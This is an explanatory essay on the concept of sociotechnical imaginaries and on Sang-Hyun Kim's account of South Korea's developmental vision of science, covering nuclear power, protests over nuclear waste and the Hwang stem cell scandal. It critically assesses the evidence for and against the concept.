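# Sang-Hyun Kim on South Korea's Developmental Imaginary, and Its Use in Reading National AI Strategies

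## What is a sociotechnical imaginary?

A sociotechnical imaginary is a society's shared vision of a desirable future that it hopes to reach through science and technology. Its institutions support this vision and perform it in public. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and technology shape the rest of society and are shaped by it. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, originated the concept and developed it with Sang-Hyun Kim, a historian and sociologist of science. Kim studies South Korea and argues that its state has long imagined science and technology chiefly as means of making the nation strong, self-reliant and competitive. Other scholars have since applied the concept to national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set goals, spending and rules for artificial intelligence.

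The Harvard STS Program's profile *Sang-Hyun Kim* lists a doctorate in materials chemistry from Oxford, a second in the history and sociology of science from Edinburgh, a postdoctoral post at Harvard from 2007 to 2009, and an associate professorship at Hanyang University in South Korea. At Harvard, Kim worked on a project funded by the US National Science Foundation. The proposal, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, compared the United States, South Korea and Germany across three technologies: nuclear power (old), stem cells and cloning (current), and nanotechnology (emerging). Some reviewers of an earlier draft had wanted the project to cover only stem cells. The applicants replied that a single case would hide whatever recurs across a nation's projects. This seems right, because if the same picture of the country's future appears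 in both a reactor programme and a cloning laboratory, it probably does not come from the technology.

### The developmental state and the vision behind it

A developmental state makes rapid industrial growth its main purpose and steers private firms and investment towards it. South Korea is a standard example. Jasanoff and colleagues described its foremost goal as catching up with richer economies through exports, with almost every need except national security coming second. The policy of the 1970s and 1980s was "growth first, distribution later". Officials, politicians and business leaders drove science policy together, advised by elite scientists and engineers. Ordinary citizens had no say in it and were expected to support the effort dutifully.

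Developmentalism is the belief that economic growth and industrialisation measure a society's progress and are its main duty. This belief is distinct from the institutions and policies used to pursue growth, since a government can direct investment to favoured factories by decree without convincing anyone. An imaginary is the vision that makes it seem right for the state to direct investment and postpone distributing the gains.

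For the Korean version, Kim writes of developmental nationalism, the form of developmentalism that imagines the nation as one community with shared economic interests and goals. "Developmental-state imaginary" is a convenient label for it, but not Kim's. Jasanoff and Kim use the phrase "atoms for development" for nuclear power. A note in their *Containing the Atom* (2009) gives a short example of the vision entering an institution. The authoritarian constitution that President Park Chung Hee issued in 1972 to extend his time in office contained a new article on the development of the national economy "and of science and technology for this goal", wording that gives science no other goal.

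### Two definitions

In sociology, a social imaginary is the way a people pictures its life together, both how things usually go and how they ought to go, as Making Science Public's *Imagining imaginaries* (2015) explains. "Imaginary" is a noun here and does not mean "unreal". The Harvard STS Program's *Imagined Social Collectives* lists Benedict Anderson, who explained nations as communities that their members imagine, among the precedents for Jasanoff and Kim's idea of sociotechnical imaginaries. The anthropologist George Marcus had also written about "technoscientific imaginaries", and Jasanoff and Kim moved the focus from scientists to states and societies at large.

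Jasanoff and Kim introduced the concept in print in *Containing the Atom*, where they defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" visible in the design and completion of "nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects". In this definition, both the people who imagine and the projects they build belong to a nation.

Six years later, in Jasanoff and Kim's edited volume *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on shared understandings of a social order that is "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology". The definition excludes one person's vision, as well as a popular idea that no institution adopts. The phrase "supportive of" makes the relationship circular, because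 the good society that technology helps create also supports further technology.

That loop is a case of co-production, the idea that scientific and technical orders and social orders shape each other as they are made. Co-production alone doesn't explain why one pairing of technology and society prevails over another. Imaginaries are meant to help explain this, according to the Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*. The project is part of a website for which the program credits Jasanoff with the concept and editing, and Kim with a major share of the content.

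The 2015 wording no longer mentions nations. Jasanoff allowed corporations, social movements and professional societies to hold imaginaries, and the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* adds foundations such as Gates and Rockefeller, and domains of practice such as medicine and law. Individuals' visions do not qualify until they "take hold in other minds" and people start working to realise them. A second formulation in the book, which CASTAC (2024) quotes, also covers collective resistance to undesirable futures. Austria's refusal of nuclear power, the subject of one chapter, fits this formulation much better than it fits "desirable futures".

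Extending the definition to organised groups lets researchers treat protesters as people with their own vision of the future, as Kim's chapter in the 2015 book does for South Korean social movements. The 2009 wording treated them as obstacles to the state's project. But the extension also makes it harder to tell whose imaginary is being described, because an "organised group" is less clearly defined than a nation, which has borders, citizens and a government. Mark Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, questions Jasanoff's condition that a vision becomes an imaginary once a community adopts it, since it is unclear when that happens. He suspects that people call a vision "communal" after it has spread, then mistake that label for the reason it spread. He adds that a vision can be widely held but weakly institutionalised, or the reverse, so two "imaginaries" may be quite different things.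 He also tentatively doubts that the concept allows for disagreement within a single imaginary.

Jasanoff saw the danger of calling every forecast an imaginary, and the requirement of communal adoption was meant to prevent it, but does not do so reliably. This is less of a problem in the Korean case than in most, because ministries, budgets and a constitutional article make it easy to document that the imaginary was "institutionally stabilised". It is harder to show that it was "collectively held", since a constitution issued by a dictator is better evidence of what the dictator wanted than of what the public did.

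The looser definition has spread. In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) found 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited the 2009 article or the 2015 book, and narrowed them to 306 papers, in 150 journals, that used the concept substantively. Fewer than ten of the 306 studied historical imaginaries, so Kim's work is unusual in following one vision over decades.

### Agendas, narratives and frames

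Much of what governments publish about technology is easy to confuse with an imaginary. The Harvard STS Program draws the boundaries by contrast.

A policy agenda is the list of problems a government has decided to act on. It is explicit, concerns particular issues, and sets goals that voters can hold someone responsible for missing. An imaginary has these qualities to a lesser degree. A plan to build two reactors by a given year belongs on an agenda, while the sense that a country without its own reactors is not yet fully developed belongs to an imaginary. On the same grounds, the programme distinguishes imaginaries from problem frames, the ways people define what an issue is about.

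Master narratives, a term from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, are the grand stories by which a society explains itself. They draw mainly on historical memory, whereas imaginaries look mainly to the future. The difference is one of degree, and a country whose vision of the future is about catching up also has its past in view.

Imaginaries also differ from media frames, which the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani called "media packages" in their study of how American media presented nuclear power. A package consists of words and images, while an imaginary often involves state power and the management of dissent as well. Gamson and Modigliani observed that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared in the media over a ten-year period that included the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. In a footnote to *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim call this observation misleading.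 They cite a Google image search that returned some 40,800 mushroom clouds and argue, following the historian Spencer Weart, that the link between bomb and reactor need not be explicit to be real. The search result is poor evidence about what newspapers printed decades earlier. Weart's point is stronger, but a researcher who may count unspoken associations will have trouble showing that one is absent.

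Later writers distinguished imaginaries from expectations, which are the forecasts that firms and laboratories use to attract money and allies for a particular technology. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Industry 4.0", the German programme for digitising factories. A trade association telling its members how the technology would affect their costs was stating an expectation. The imaginary was the wider vision of Germany's industrial future that made the forecast plausible.

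### Why compare countries?

If an imaginary consists largely of what policymakers take for granted, they will seldom write it down as such, and a researcher who shares it may not notice it. A second country makes it visible. The project therefore began with national case studies, asking in each about national needs, solidarity, the treatment of past and future, competitiveness, and risks and benefits, and then set the results side by side. Jasanoff and colleagues stated beforehand what they expected to find:

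| | United States | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of experts | Keep science apart from politics to produce objectivity | Lend authority to policy | Reason collectively |
| Role of the public | Stakeholders | Bearers of national interests | Reasoning agents |
| Feared outcome | Over-regulation; terrorism | Falling behind | Lawless innovation |
| Hoped-for benefit | Staying ahead; winning | Catching up; developing | Regeneration; regaining a lost position |

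The rows on experts and the public are close to another of Jasanoff's concepts, civic epistemology, meaning the customary ways a country's public tests knowledge claims that bear on political decisions. Unlike an imaginary, which concerns the future a public wants, civic epistemology concerns what that public will believe and on whose word.

The South Korean column, written before the casework, already contains many of the casework's later findings. It was not improper for the applicants to have these expectations, and they said they would test and refine them. But interpretation offers fewer chances than a statistical test would to show that such expectations are wrong.

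Political scientists also compare countries, usually to find an independent variable, the factor that explains a difference in some outcome chosen in advance. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling study meanings and do not claim to isolate such a factor. They do not take "nation" or "national interest" as given, because they think science policy helps to create both. If a nuclear programme helped to create the idea of the national interest later used to justify it, that idea cannot be a separate cause of the programme.

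This is consistent, but it limits what the concept can explain. The Harvard STS Program still holds that imaginaries "help explain" why some visions win support over others. A good interpretive study can show why a decision made sense to the people who made it, but it does not settle the causal question of how much the vision contributed compared with money, allies or the price of oil.

### Four phases

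In the concluding chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff traces imaginaries through four phases: origin, embedding, resistance and extension.

An imaginary originates with an individual or a small elite. One chapter traces how the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes's personal plans for mines, farms and racially separate building grew into the infrastructure of South Africa's racist state. Embedding ties the vision to tangible things, rules and cultural habits. Resistance can be criticism, protest or a rival vision of the future. Extension carries the imaginary somewhere new, where people have to embed it again in local terms. Hendriks and colleagues cite a study by Sebastian Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff of three countries that imported the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's innovation model. Britain turned it into a local cluster at Cambridge to revive national leadership, Portugal turned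 it into a nationwide network to make up for lagging development, and Singapore turned it into a global alliance to escape the limits of a small city-state.

Not every vision goes through all the phases. In Sweden, technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air won over technical experts and some policymakers but never resonated with the wider society. The scheme also has no phase for how imaginaries end, a gap that Sarah Ruth Sippel and Oane Visser have asked researchers to fill. This gap matters for South Korea, where the puzzle is why protest and democracy did not end the imaginary.

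### Culture and depth

Matthew Paskins of Aberystwyth University, reviewing *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, found the concept useful but the book "strikingly uninterested in the materials and mechanisms of cultural mediation". Jasanoff calls political life a form of collective storytelling, yet there is little in the chapters about actual stories, or about the songs, sermons, films and football matches through which people might absorb a vision of the future. Paskins's best example is from the chapter on Rwanda, in which schoolchildren at the opening of a telecentre performed a skit they had written about how computers would transform their lives. The skit's content isn't discussed in the chapter.

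*Containing the Atom* partly conceded this point in 2009, in a note that grants that mass media, popular culture and visual materials play "critically important roles" but places them outside the article's scope. Jasanoff and Kim therefore agree with Paskins in principle but leave the work to others, at least in that article. The omission also affects the Korean evidence, which includes newspapers and a 1986 Gallup survey but relies heavily on presidential speeches, white papers and the official histories of nuclear institutes. These official sources document how the imaginary was performed better than how the public received it.

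Paskins's other objection is more fundamental. Jasanoff and Kim draw on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who describes social imaginaries as the tacit common sense of an age and holds that some of them change what anyone is able to imagine. The rise of secularism, for example, altered the lives of believers and unbelievers alike, whether they wanted it or not. Paskins finds little indication of whether sociotechnical imaginaries work at that level or are closer to official visions that a citizen can accept or reject. He adds that the belief built into the definition, that advances in science and technology can bring about a shared form of life, is itself an imaginary with a history, and that not everyone holds it.

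Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's texts give reasons to see a sociotechnical imaginary both as a shared background assumption and as a vision people can consciously reject. Imaginaries are less explicit than agendas, and the three authors' proposal, citing Taylor, describes imagination as a key component in the making of social order, which suggests that people absorb imaginaries without choosing them. But the same proposal says that several imaginaries compete within any society, and that some last longer because states control media, defence and policy. People can compare and reject competing visions. The answer probably varies from case to case, and one way to check is to look at what opponents argued. If those who fought a reactor or a research programme still argued about what would best develop the nation, the imaginary had become part of both sides' common sense.

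## How did nuclear power become a project of national development in South Korea?

*Containing the Atom* begins its South Korean history before the country was founded. In January 1947, when American troops occupied the south of the peninsula, the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* was running columns titled "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". Science was already linked to nation-building, and successive presidents made nuclear power part of that effort.

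### From anti-communist strength to a self-reliant economy

Nuclear technology came to South Korea through Atoms for Peace, a US programme that offered it to friendly countries for civilian use after President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations. South Korea had just come out of a war and had an income of about $80 a head. In *Technological Catching-up of Nuclear Power Plant in Korea*, Lee and Lee (2016), both of the state's Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, recount how three Koreans brought 1,132 papers home from a Geneva conference in 1955, formed a study group and drafted an atomic energy law. The United States then paid $350,000 towards a research reactor, about half its price. The reactor reached full power in 1962.

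Rhee Syngman, president from 1948 to 1960, saw nuclear technology as a source of strength against communism. The physicist Yoon Se-Won later recalled a visit to the presidential office in 1957 at which Rhee asked whether building atomic bombs was technically feasible.

Park Chung Hee, who took power in a coup in 1961 and ruled until his assassination in 1979, linked nuclear power to a self-reliant economy. In this vision, scientists had a duty to do useful work for the nation, and other citizens had a duty to support them. Jasanoff and Kim cite Park's 1966 address to the first national congress of scientists and technologists, and a 1967 prospectus for a Science and Technology Supporters' Association. In *The Political Power-Mediated Expansion of Science and Technology*, the historian Geun Bae Kim (2018) describes a telegram in which Park asked a ceramics engineer working in the United States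 to come home and contribute to the "fatherland's modernization". The engineer returned and became the first minister of science and technology.

Geun Bae Kim also looks at what scientists got in return. Professors wanted money for basic research, while officials wanted technology that factories could use immediately, and the officials mostly prevailed. Choi Hyung Sup, a metallurgist who had run the atomic research institute, became head of a new, generously funded institute for applied research and then served as science minister for more than seven years. As government support grew, the scientific community "quickly adopted pro-governmental positions". Because this was a bargain as well as a vision, the speeches can't by themselves show whether a scientist who applauded Park believed in the self-reliant nation or wanted a laboratory.

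### Plans, a constitution and reactors

Jasanoff and Kim date the state's long-term nuclear plan to 1969, though their own reference list gives 1968, as do Lee and Lee. The government wanted two 500-megawatt plants by 1976, but foreign loans covered only one. In June 1970 Korea signed a turnkey contract with the American firm Westinghouse, which took responsibility for the whole plant and would hand it over ready to run. Site work began that September at Kori, on the south-east coast. The materials Korean industry supplied were items such as cement, sand and steel bars.

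Park's 1972 constitution came while Kori-1 was under construction, and its clause on science stood in the chapter on the economy.

Kori-1 started up in 1978, about two and a half years late. Like Kori-1, the next two plants, one from Westinghouse and one from Canada, were turnkey projects. For Kori-3 and Kori-4, the state utility, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), split the work into packages so that Korean firms could take some of them. Then in September 1984 the government set a target of mastering 95 per cent of nuclear plant technology by 1995, with separate targets of 95 per cent for design, 97 per cent for manufacturing and 100 per cent for construction.

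South Korea bought the knowledge it needed to build its own reactors. Reactor makers were short of orders in the mid-1980s, and Korea made technology transfer a condition of the contract. By 1987 the American firm Combustion Engineering had agreed to a ten-year transfer, with no royalties on later exports. Korean engineers worked with the firm to shrink its 1,300-megawatt design to 1,000 megawatts for Yonggwang-3 and Yonggwang-4, making about a hundred modifications. The American firm was now formally a subcontractor, but it still carried the warranty because no Korean company could. Korean companies took on that responsibility with Ulchin-3 and Ulchin-4, finished in 1998 and 1999, which became the first "Korean Standard Nuclear Plants". "Self-reliance" here meant being able to build, guarantee and sell a reactor, even if the original design was foreign.

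South Korea soon put the standard reactor to diplomatic use, undertaking to supply it to North Korea through an international consortium. Even many activists with anti-nuclear sympathies welcomed the plan as a way of easing tension. Exports for profit came just after Jasanoff and Kim published their study. In December 2009, a Korean consortium won an $18.6 billion tender in the United Arab Emirates, which Berthélemy and Lévêque (2011) discuss in *Korea nuclear exports*. South Korea's autonomy still had limits. As *U.S. and South Korean Cooperation in the World Nuclear Energy Market* explains, the country needed a cooperation agreement with Washington for its nuclear trade.

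### Which dangers counted

In this vision, the great danger was failing to develop, and safety was a technical detail for specialists. Jasanoff and Kim found safety framed this way repeatedly in the annual reports of the research institute and the government. Chun Doo Hwan, the general who seized power after Park's death, told economic ministers in 1981 to shorten construction times, including those for nuclear plants, "with a view towards maximum economic profits". The journalist Tim Shorrock quotes him in *Nuclear Dangers in South Korea* (1983). Shorrock had also obtained a confidential safety review by Salomon Levy, a former General Electric executive. Levy reported an impression that managers were pressing safety staff not to delay schedules. Trainee operators at Kori could retake their examination until they passed. Shorrock campaigned against nuclear exports to South Korea, but Levy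 came from the industry, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss.

South Korea had no independent regulator to object. The government assigned regulation of Kori-1 to the atomic research institute, whose purpose was to develop nuclear technology. There was no separate safety institute until 1990. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2009), a single bureau of the science ministry was still both promoting nuclear activities and licensing reactors in 2009. The United States had also combined promotion and regulation in one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, until Congress broke it up in 1974.

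The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 tested this ranking of dangers. Korean newspapers ran several articles on safety in the first days of April, but a malfunction at Kori-1 was accepted as a minor mechanical and electrical fault. Lee and Lee list South Korea's responses as stricter requirements for the next plants, a safety centre inside the research institute, and a 1982 law with separate permits for construction and operation. However, Levy found no detailed Korean action plan three years after the accident, and the Kori training simulator still could not reproduce boiling in the reactor coolant, a central feature of what had gone wrong. Construction went ahead, and South Korea built six reactors in the 1980s.

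The contrast with America is a little less neat than it looks, because the American market had collapsed before the accident. Hayes, Shorrock and Zarsky (1984) point out in *Korea: A Nuclear Bonanza* that by 1978, cancellations of American plants had matched or exceeded new orders for three years running.

The ranking shows in Korea's limits on liability for nuclear accidents, though some published figures need correcting. *Containing the Atom* gives the maximum liability as 3 billion won in 1975 (about $6.2 million), 6 billion in 1987 and 50 billion in 2001, against an American total of $10 billion. But according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the 2001 amendment set the operator's liability at 300 million SDR (an International Monetary Fund unit of account), which Lee and Bang (2018), in *Legal Policy Study on Nuclear Liability Principle of Nuclear Operator*, convert to about 500 billion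 won. The 50 billion was the insurance that the operator had to buy for each site, a sum that regulators raised tenfold from July 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korea increases nuclear liability*. The two earlier figures may be insurance sums as well.

At roughly 1,000 won to the dollar, the Korean cap was about a twentieth of the American one, rather than the two-hundredth implied by the article's figure. Insurance per site was about a sixth of the American $300 million. For 1975, the right comparison is with that year's American cap of $560 million, which was still about ninety times the Korean figure.

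The gap is real, but it is only partial evidence of how Koreans ranked risks. The country was much poorer, and its utility belonged to the state, which could choose to pay victims more than the cap. The law's stated aims don't help either, because Korea's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Act* (1969) pairs protecting victims with "the sound development of nuclear business", much as the American statute of 1957 does. The missing regulator and the pressure on schedules are better evidence.

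### The comparison with the United States

Jasanoff and Kim compare the United States and South Korea under six headings, beginning with risks. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control. The article calls this "containment", a word that also refers to the concrete shell around a reactor and the Cold War policy of hemming in the Soviet Union. The risk in America was that radiation would escape, whereas in Korea it was that the nation would be left behind, and "atoms for development" was the remedy.

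American policy therefore concentrated on safety rules, licensing and insurance, while Korean policy concentrated on acquiring the ability to build nuclear plants. For an American living near a reactor, the stakes were health, property and a legal claim. The Korean state treated someone in the same position mainly as a member of a nation whose growth and independence depended on the plant.

Americans fought over nuclear safety and waste in hearings and courts. Residents near Three Mile Island, for instance, argued that restarting the undamaged reactor would harm their mental health. South Korea had little open controversy before the mid-1980s. When critics did speak up, they argued, among other things, that American companies were dumping reactors on the country, an objection to dependence as much as to radiation.

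"Closures" are the ways disputes end. In the American cases, the Supreme Court generally told judges to leave technical questions to the expert agency. In 1983 it ruled that regulators need not consider the residents' fears, and in another case that year it accepted the regulators' assumption that buried waste would release no radiation. These rulings settled the law, but political disputes continued, including the long fight over the Yucca Mountain waste site in Nevada. The Korean government ended disputes by deciding them itself, by calling in foreign experts (it asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to review the scaled-down Yonggwang design), and later by providing $300 million for the region that would take the waste.

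The last heading, civic epistemologies, covers how each country tested experts' claims. Americans did so in open confrontation, with rival experts, published numbers and cross-examination. In South Korea, the state's own scientists vouched for the claims, backed when necessary by a foreign authority. The two countries differed less than the article suggests, because American judges also ended up deferring to official experts. But American opponents of nuclear power got a hearing first, and Koreans under Park and Chun did not.

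### Would the record look the same without an imaginary?

Kori-1 was a Westinghouse reactor, and its builders followed American codes and regulatory guides. The same kind of reactor was treated as a hazard to contain in the United States and celebrated as an achievement in South Korea, so the difference can't have come from the technology itself. But the comparison can't show that an imaginary made the difference, because the two countries also differed in wealth, fuel and form of government, and because the United States was selling reactors while South Korea was buying them.

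Energy scarcity explains much of South Korea's interest in nuclear power. Lee and Lee describe a country with poor-quality coal that would run out in about twenty-five years, limited hydropower and a growing dependence on imported oil. In the early 1960s, planners judged nuclear power premature, partly because the grid was too small to survive losing such a large plant. They later estimated that nuclear electricity would cost about 6 per cent less than electricity from oil, and that was before the price of oil nearly quadrupled between 1972 and 1974. Scarcity and cost are enough to explain why Korea bought reactors, without appealing to a vision of nationhood. But they don't explain why it would want more than foreign turnkey plants, which could supply the electricity it needed.

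American export interests explain the choice of supplier better than the programme itself. *How the South Korean Energy Program Has Been Saving the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (Shorrock, 1982) draws on hundreds of diplomatic cables. In July 1969 the Secretary of State told the embassy in Seoul to warn officials informally that if a non-American firm won the first contract, the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, would not lend equivalent sums for other projects. Shorrock concludes that this threat secured the deal. That is doubtful, because he also quotes a letter from May 1969 in which Westinghouse's president thanked the bank for having encouraged Korea to award it the project. The threat may have stopped Korea from changing its mind. The $2.5 billion in loans for Westinghouse's Korean contracts is stronger evidence that American export interests mattered. But those interests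 do not readily explain why Korea learned to build and export its own reactors, since a seller has no obvious interest in helping a customer do so.

Washington cared about more than sales. It also tried to dissuade France from selling Korea nuclear technology because it feared a Korean bomb, as *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* recounts. The fear was well founded, since Park authorised a programme to develop weapons technology in late 1974, according to a CIA report discussed in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. This gives self-reliance a military motive, which Jang (2017), in *The Development of South Korea's Nuclear Energy Industry*, counts as one of three political causes of the nuclear power programme, along with Atoms for Peace and competition among suppliers. Jang agrees with Jasanoff and Kim that economics alone cannot explain the programme, but explains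 it without using the concept of an imaginary. The weapons motive fits the 1970s much better than it fits the 95 per cent target, which came in 1984, after Park's weapons effort had failed.

Dictatorship is the most serious rival explanation for the public's silence. A 1980 World Bank report found no public opposition to nuclear power, but raised the question of whether people had heard the whole case. Activists told Shorrock that nuclear power worried them and that they could do nothing about it until they had democracy. Jasanoff and Kim point to historians who find real popular consent under Park, and there probably was some, but the silence isn't evidence of it. Mina Lee (2025), in *Atomic Dissociation in South Korea*, offers a cultural explanation close to Jasanoff and Kim's, in which Koreans embraced the promise of the atom while suppressing the memory of Hiroshima. But she also finds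 that technocrats, scientists and dissidents approached the technology differently, which makes a single shared vision in the 1970s less likely.

The rival explanations are weakest in accounting for the insistence on a Korean reactor. Practical considerations could explain it, since suppliers were offering their technology on good terms and local manufacture saved foreign currency. But officials and engineers also spoke about it in other ways. Lee and Lee recall a fear that without its own energy technology Korea might never escape a "least developed country" syndrome. They also count nuclear power as a domestic energy source when calculating how much it saved in imports, although they say Korea's uranium was not worth mining.

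## Why did protest and democracy not displace the imaginary?

In June 1987, weeks of mass demonstrations forced Chun Doo Hwan's government to accept direct presidential elections. People who disliked the developmental vision could now organise, publish and vote, and many did. Yet twenty years later Jasanoff and colleagues judged the underlying logic of Korean science policy "essentially unchanged", which suggests that dictatorship alone had not sustained the vision.

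Kim's chapter in Jasanoff and Kim's *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, "Social Movements and Contested Sociotechnical Imaginaries in South Korea", is about people who objected to the developmental imaginary. Paskins describes its subject as the attitudes of South Korean social movements towards economic development and new technology. The chapter probably covers stem cell research, since the publisher lists Korean stem cell research among the book's cases and no other chapter is on Korea. The detailed evidence is in two separate articles, *Containing the Atom* on nuclear power and *The Politics of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in South Korea* (Kim, 2014) on cloning and stem cells.

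### Nuclear waste and local protest

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which happened while Chun was still in power, made a reactor accident easier for South Koreans to imagine, but a year later the government went ahead with Yonggwang-3 and Yonggwang-4. Organised opposition grew after the transition to democracy, often out of local grievances. At Yonggwang, supporters and opponents of the plant argued into the mid-1990s about how far its warm discharge water spread along the coast and how much harm it did. Even if the opponents had won this dispute over measurements, South Korea would have been little closer to giving up its reactors.

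Local people had more power over nuclear waste, because a repository needs a specific site. In 1990 the government secretly chose Anmyŏn Island, off the west coast. When residents found out, they rioted, and the government dropped the plan and replaced its science minister. In 2003 the head of Buan, a rural county in the south-west, volunteered a small island in the county without the residents' consent. Months of protest followed, and thousands of riot police moved in. In February 2004 the residents held their own vote, and more than 90 per cent of voters rejected the plan.

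The state then took spent fuel, the most dangerous waste, out of the project, offered the host $300 million plus annual fees, and required a local referendum. Four places competed for the site, and Kyŏngju (also spelled Gyeongju) won in November 2005 with almost 90 per cent of its voters in favour.

Kyŏngju is weak evidence for a shared imaginary, because residents may have voted to take the waste simply for the $300 million. *The contested politics of the Asian atom* (Park and Sovacool, 2018) uses the town as one of four cases of "peripheralisation", the tendency of nuclear facilities to end up in remote and economically marginal communities. Peripheralisation can explain where the waste went without referring to a shared vision of the nation. But it leaves out how narrow the question had become, since voters in four places were asked whether they wanted the waste but not whether South Korea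 should go on producing it.

In *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, Chung, Kun Hee Kim and colleagues (2021) compared the accounts of nuclear experts, environmental activists and Buan residents on both sides of the dispute. The residents' vision of a good society was collectively held and publicly performed, as Jasanoff's 2015 definition requires, but no institution stabilised it and it never spread to the rest of the nation. Chung and colleagues describe the result as "partial" inclusiveness, in which the government invites participation but residents' understanding of their own past and future stays marginal. Buan's residents could block a site, but they had no ministry or budget to pursue a different energy policy.

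### The coalition against "developmentalist" biotechnology

Religious conservatives led the resistance to human embryo research in several other countries, but Kim finds that the most serious criticism in South Korea came from progressive activists, including feminists and environmentalists. South Korea has many Christians, but in opinion polls from the early to mid-2000s, lay Christians and non-religious people differed little on when life begins or whether scientists should use embryos.

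The activists belonged to a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted stricter social control of biotechnology in general. Its members included green groups, women's associations and the YMCA. Some drew on STS and on Scandinavian consensus conferences, at which panels of ordinary citizens question experts and write a report.

The activists had ethical and safety objections, but their main worry was political. They feared that a "capitalist–developmentalist drive" would damage the public interest and democracy, and keep South Korea from becoming a nation founded on social justice, equality, participation and sustainability. This is a full rival imaginary, because it describes the country its supporters wanted to live in and what science should do there. It is still a vision of the nation, but the activists rejected the idea that the nation needed industrial competitiveness most.

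The protesters got some regulation, though partly for reasons unrelated to them. South Korea had to introduce certain rules on biotechnology to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It also needed rules to avoid trade barriers under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. On embryo research, the science ministry promised to respect the recommendations of a bioethics commission, then failed to produce a bill. The health ministry took over with a position closer to the commission's. After more than three years of delay, parliament passed a law at the end of 2003 that banned the cloning of babies but left room for research on cloned embryos.

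### The Hwang affair

Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, was already famous for that research. In 2004 he reported in the journal *Science* that his team had made the first stem cell line from a cloned human embryo. In 2005 he reported eleven more, matched to individual patients, which raised hopes of repairing damaged spinal cords with a patient's own cells. He presented the work as a national achievement and spoke of printing "Made in Korea" on stem cells.

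*Bionationalism, stem cells, BSE, and Web 2.0 in South Korea* (2009), by Herbert Gottweis and Byoungsoo Kim, describes how Hwang's supporters reacted when the television programme *PD Notebook* questioned in November 2005 how he had obtained human eggs. They put pressure on the programme's advertisers until all of them withdrew. The health ministry announced that there was no problem with the egg supply, only a "cultural gap" between East and West. On 6 December, women gathered at the university to celebrate a thousand pledges to donate eggs to Hwang, and the ceremony opened with the national anthem.

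Hwang resigned later that month, after university investigators found that he had fabricated results. His two papers reported using 427 eggs, but the National Bioethics Committee later counted 2,221, from 119 women, some of whom worked in his laboratory.

The affair did not end public support for Hwang. Jasanoff and colleagues cite a 2006 radio poll in which nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans said they would give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce early human embryos by cloning. Support for a second chance was 76.8 per cent in a 2007 newspaper survey and 88.4 per cent in a 2008 poll.

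These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The 2006 question was conditional, and the 2007 survey was an opt-in internet poll of about 700 people. Respondents may also have wanted to forgive a fallen celebrity without endorsing his research. The reasons people gave are better evidence. Asked in 2008 why Hwang should resume work, 57.7 per cent replied that he was indispensable to a field that would bring the nation enormous wealth. Youn, Kang and Heejin Kim, in *The Never-Ending Myth*, likewise find widespread sympathy during the affair for putting the national interest ahead of scientific ethics.

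The government dropped Hwang but kept the research programme. It tightened the ethics rules, but *Between Fraud and Hope* describes continued state funding and official optimism about the economic value of stem cells. In 2008 the government refused a licence for cloning research to the foundation Hwang was then running, and the next year it licensed another Korean institute to do the same kind of work. In October 2009 a court convicted Hwang of embezzlement and illegally buying eggs.

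Scientists seem to have changed more than politicians. In August 2017 President Moon Jae-in put Park Ki-Young in charge of a new centre that would allocate research budgets. Park had been a key figure in the stem cell scandal, and critics accused her of covering up the fraud. According to *Outrage over S.Korean stem cell scandal official's new post* (2017), 240 young scientists signed a statement calling her name "a nightmare to science and technology workers". Park resigned within days.

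### Why the vision survived

One reason is that many of the state's opponents shared its view of what science was for. Kim observes that left-wing nationalists, who had a strong voice in South Korea's social movements, largely shared the logic of developmental nationalism. They criticised the military governments' science policy for not being nationalist enough, since it threatened to make the country more dependent on American technology. They were also the largest faction in the Democratic Labor Party, the main party to the left of the liberals, and they sympathised with the public support for Hwang. Other factions ran the party's policy committee, where a former activist from the movement for democratic control of science handled science policy.

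Much of the left and right shared the assumption that science exists to develop the nation, so the anti-biotechnology coalition had to argue with its own allies as well as with the government. The coalition shows, however, that some people could recognize the assumption and reject it.

The assumption was also older than the dictatorship. Kim (2017), in *Science, technology, and the imaginaries of development in South Korea*, describes a long cultural tradition of seeing science and technology as tools for national empowerment. Under Park Chung Hee, this tradition became a more concrete programme and was entrenched across the country. Supporters of democracy could therefore oppose Park and still see science and technology as tools for national empowerment.

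The elected presidents kept the imaginary. Kim Young-sam's government planned to invest $20 billion to match the G7 economies in biotechnology by 2007. Kim Dae-jung, whom a military court had sentenced to death under Chun, launched a programme to build indigenous capability in "future core" technologies. Roh Moo-hyun, a former human rights lawyer, announced a "second nation-building through science and technology", and his administration backed Hwang.

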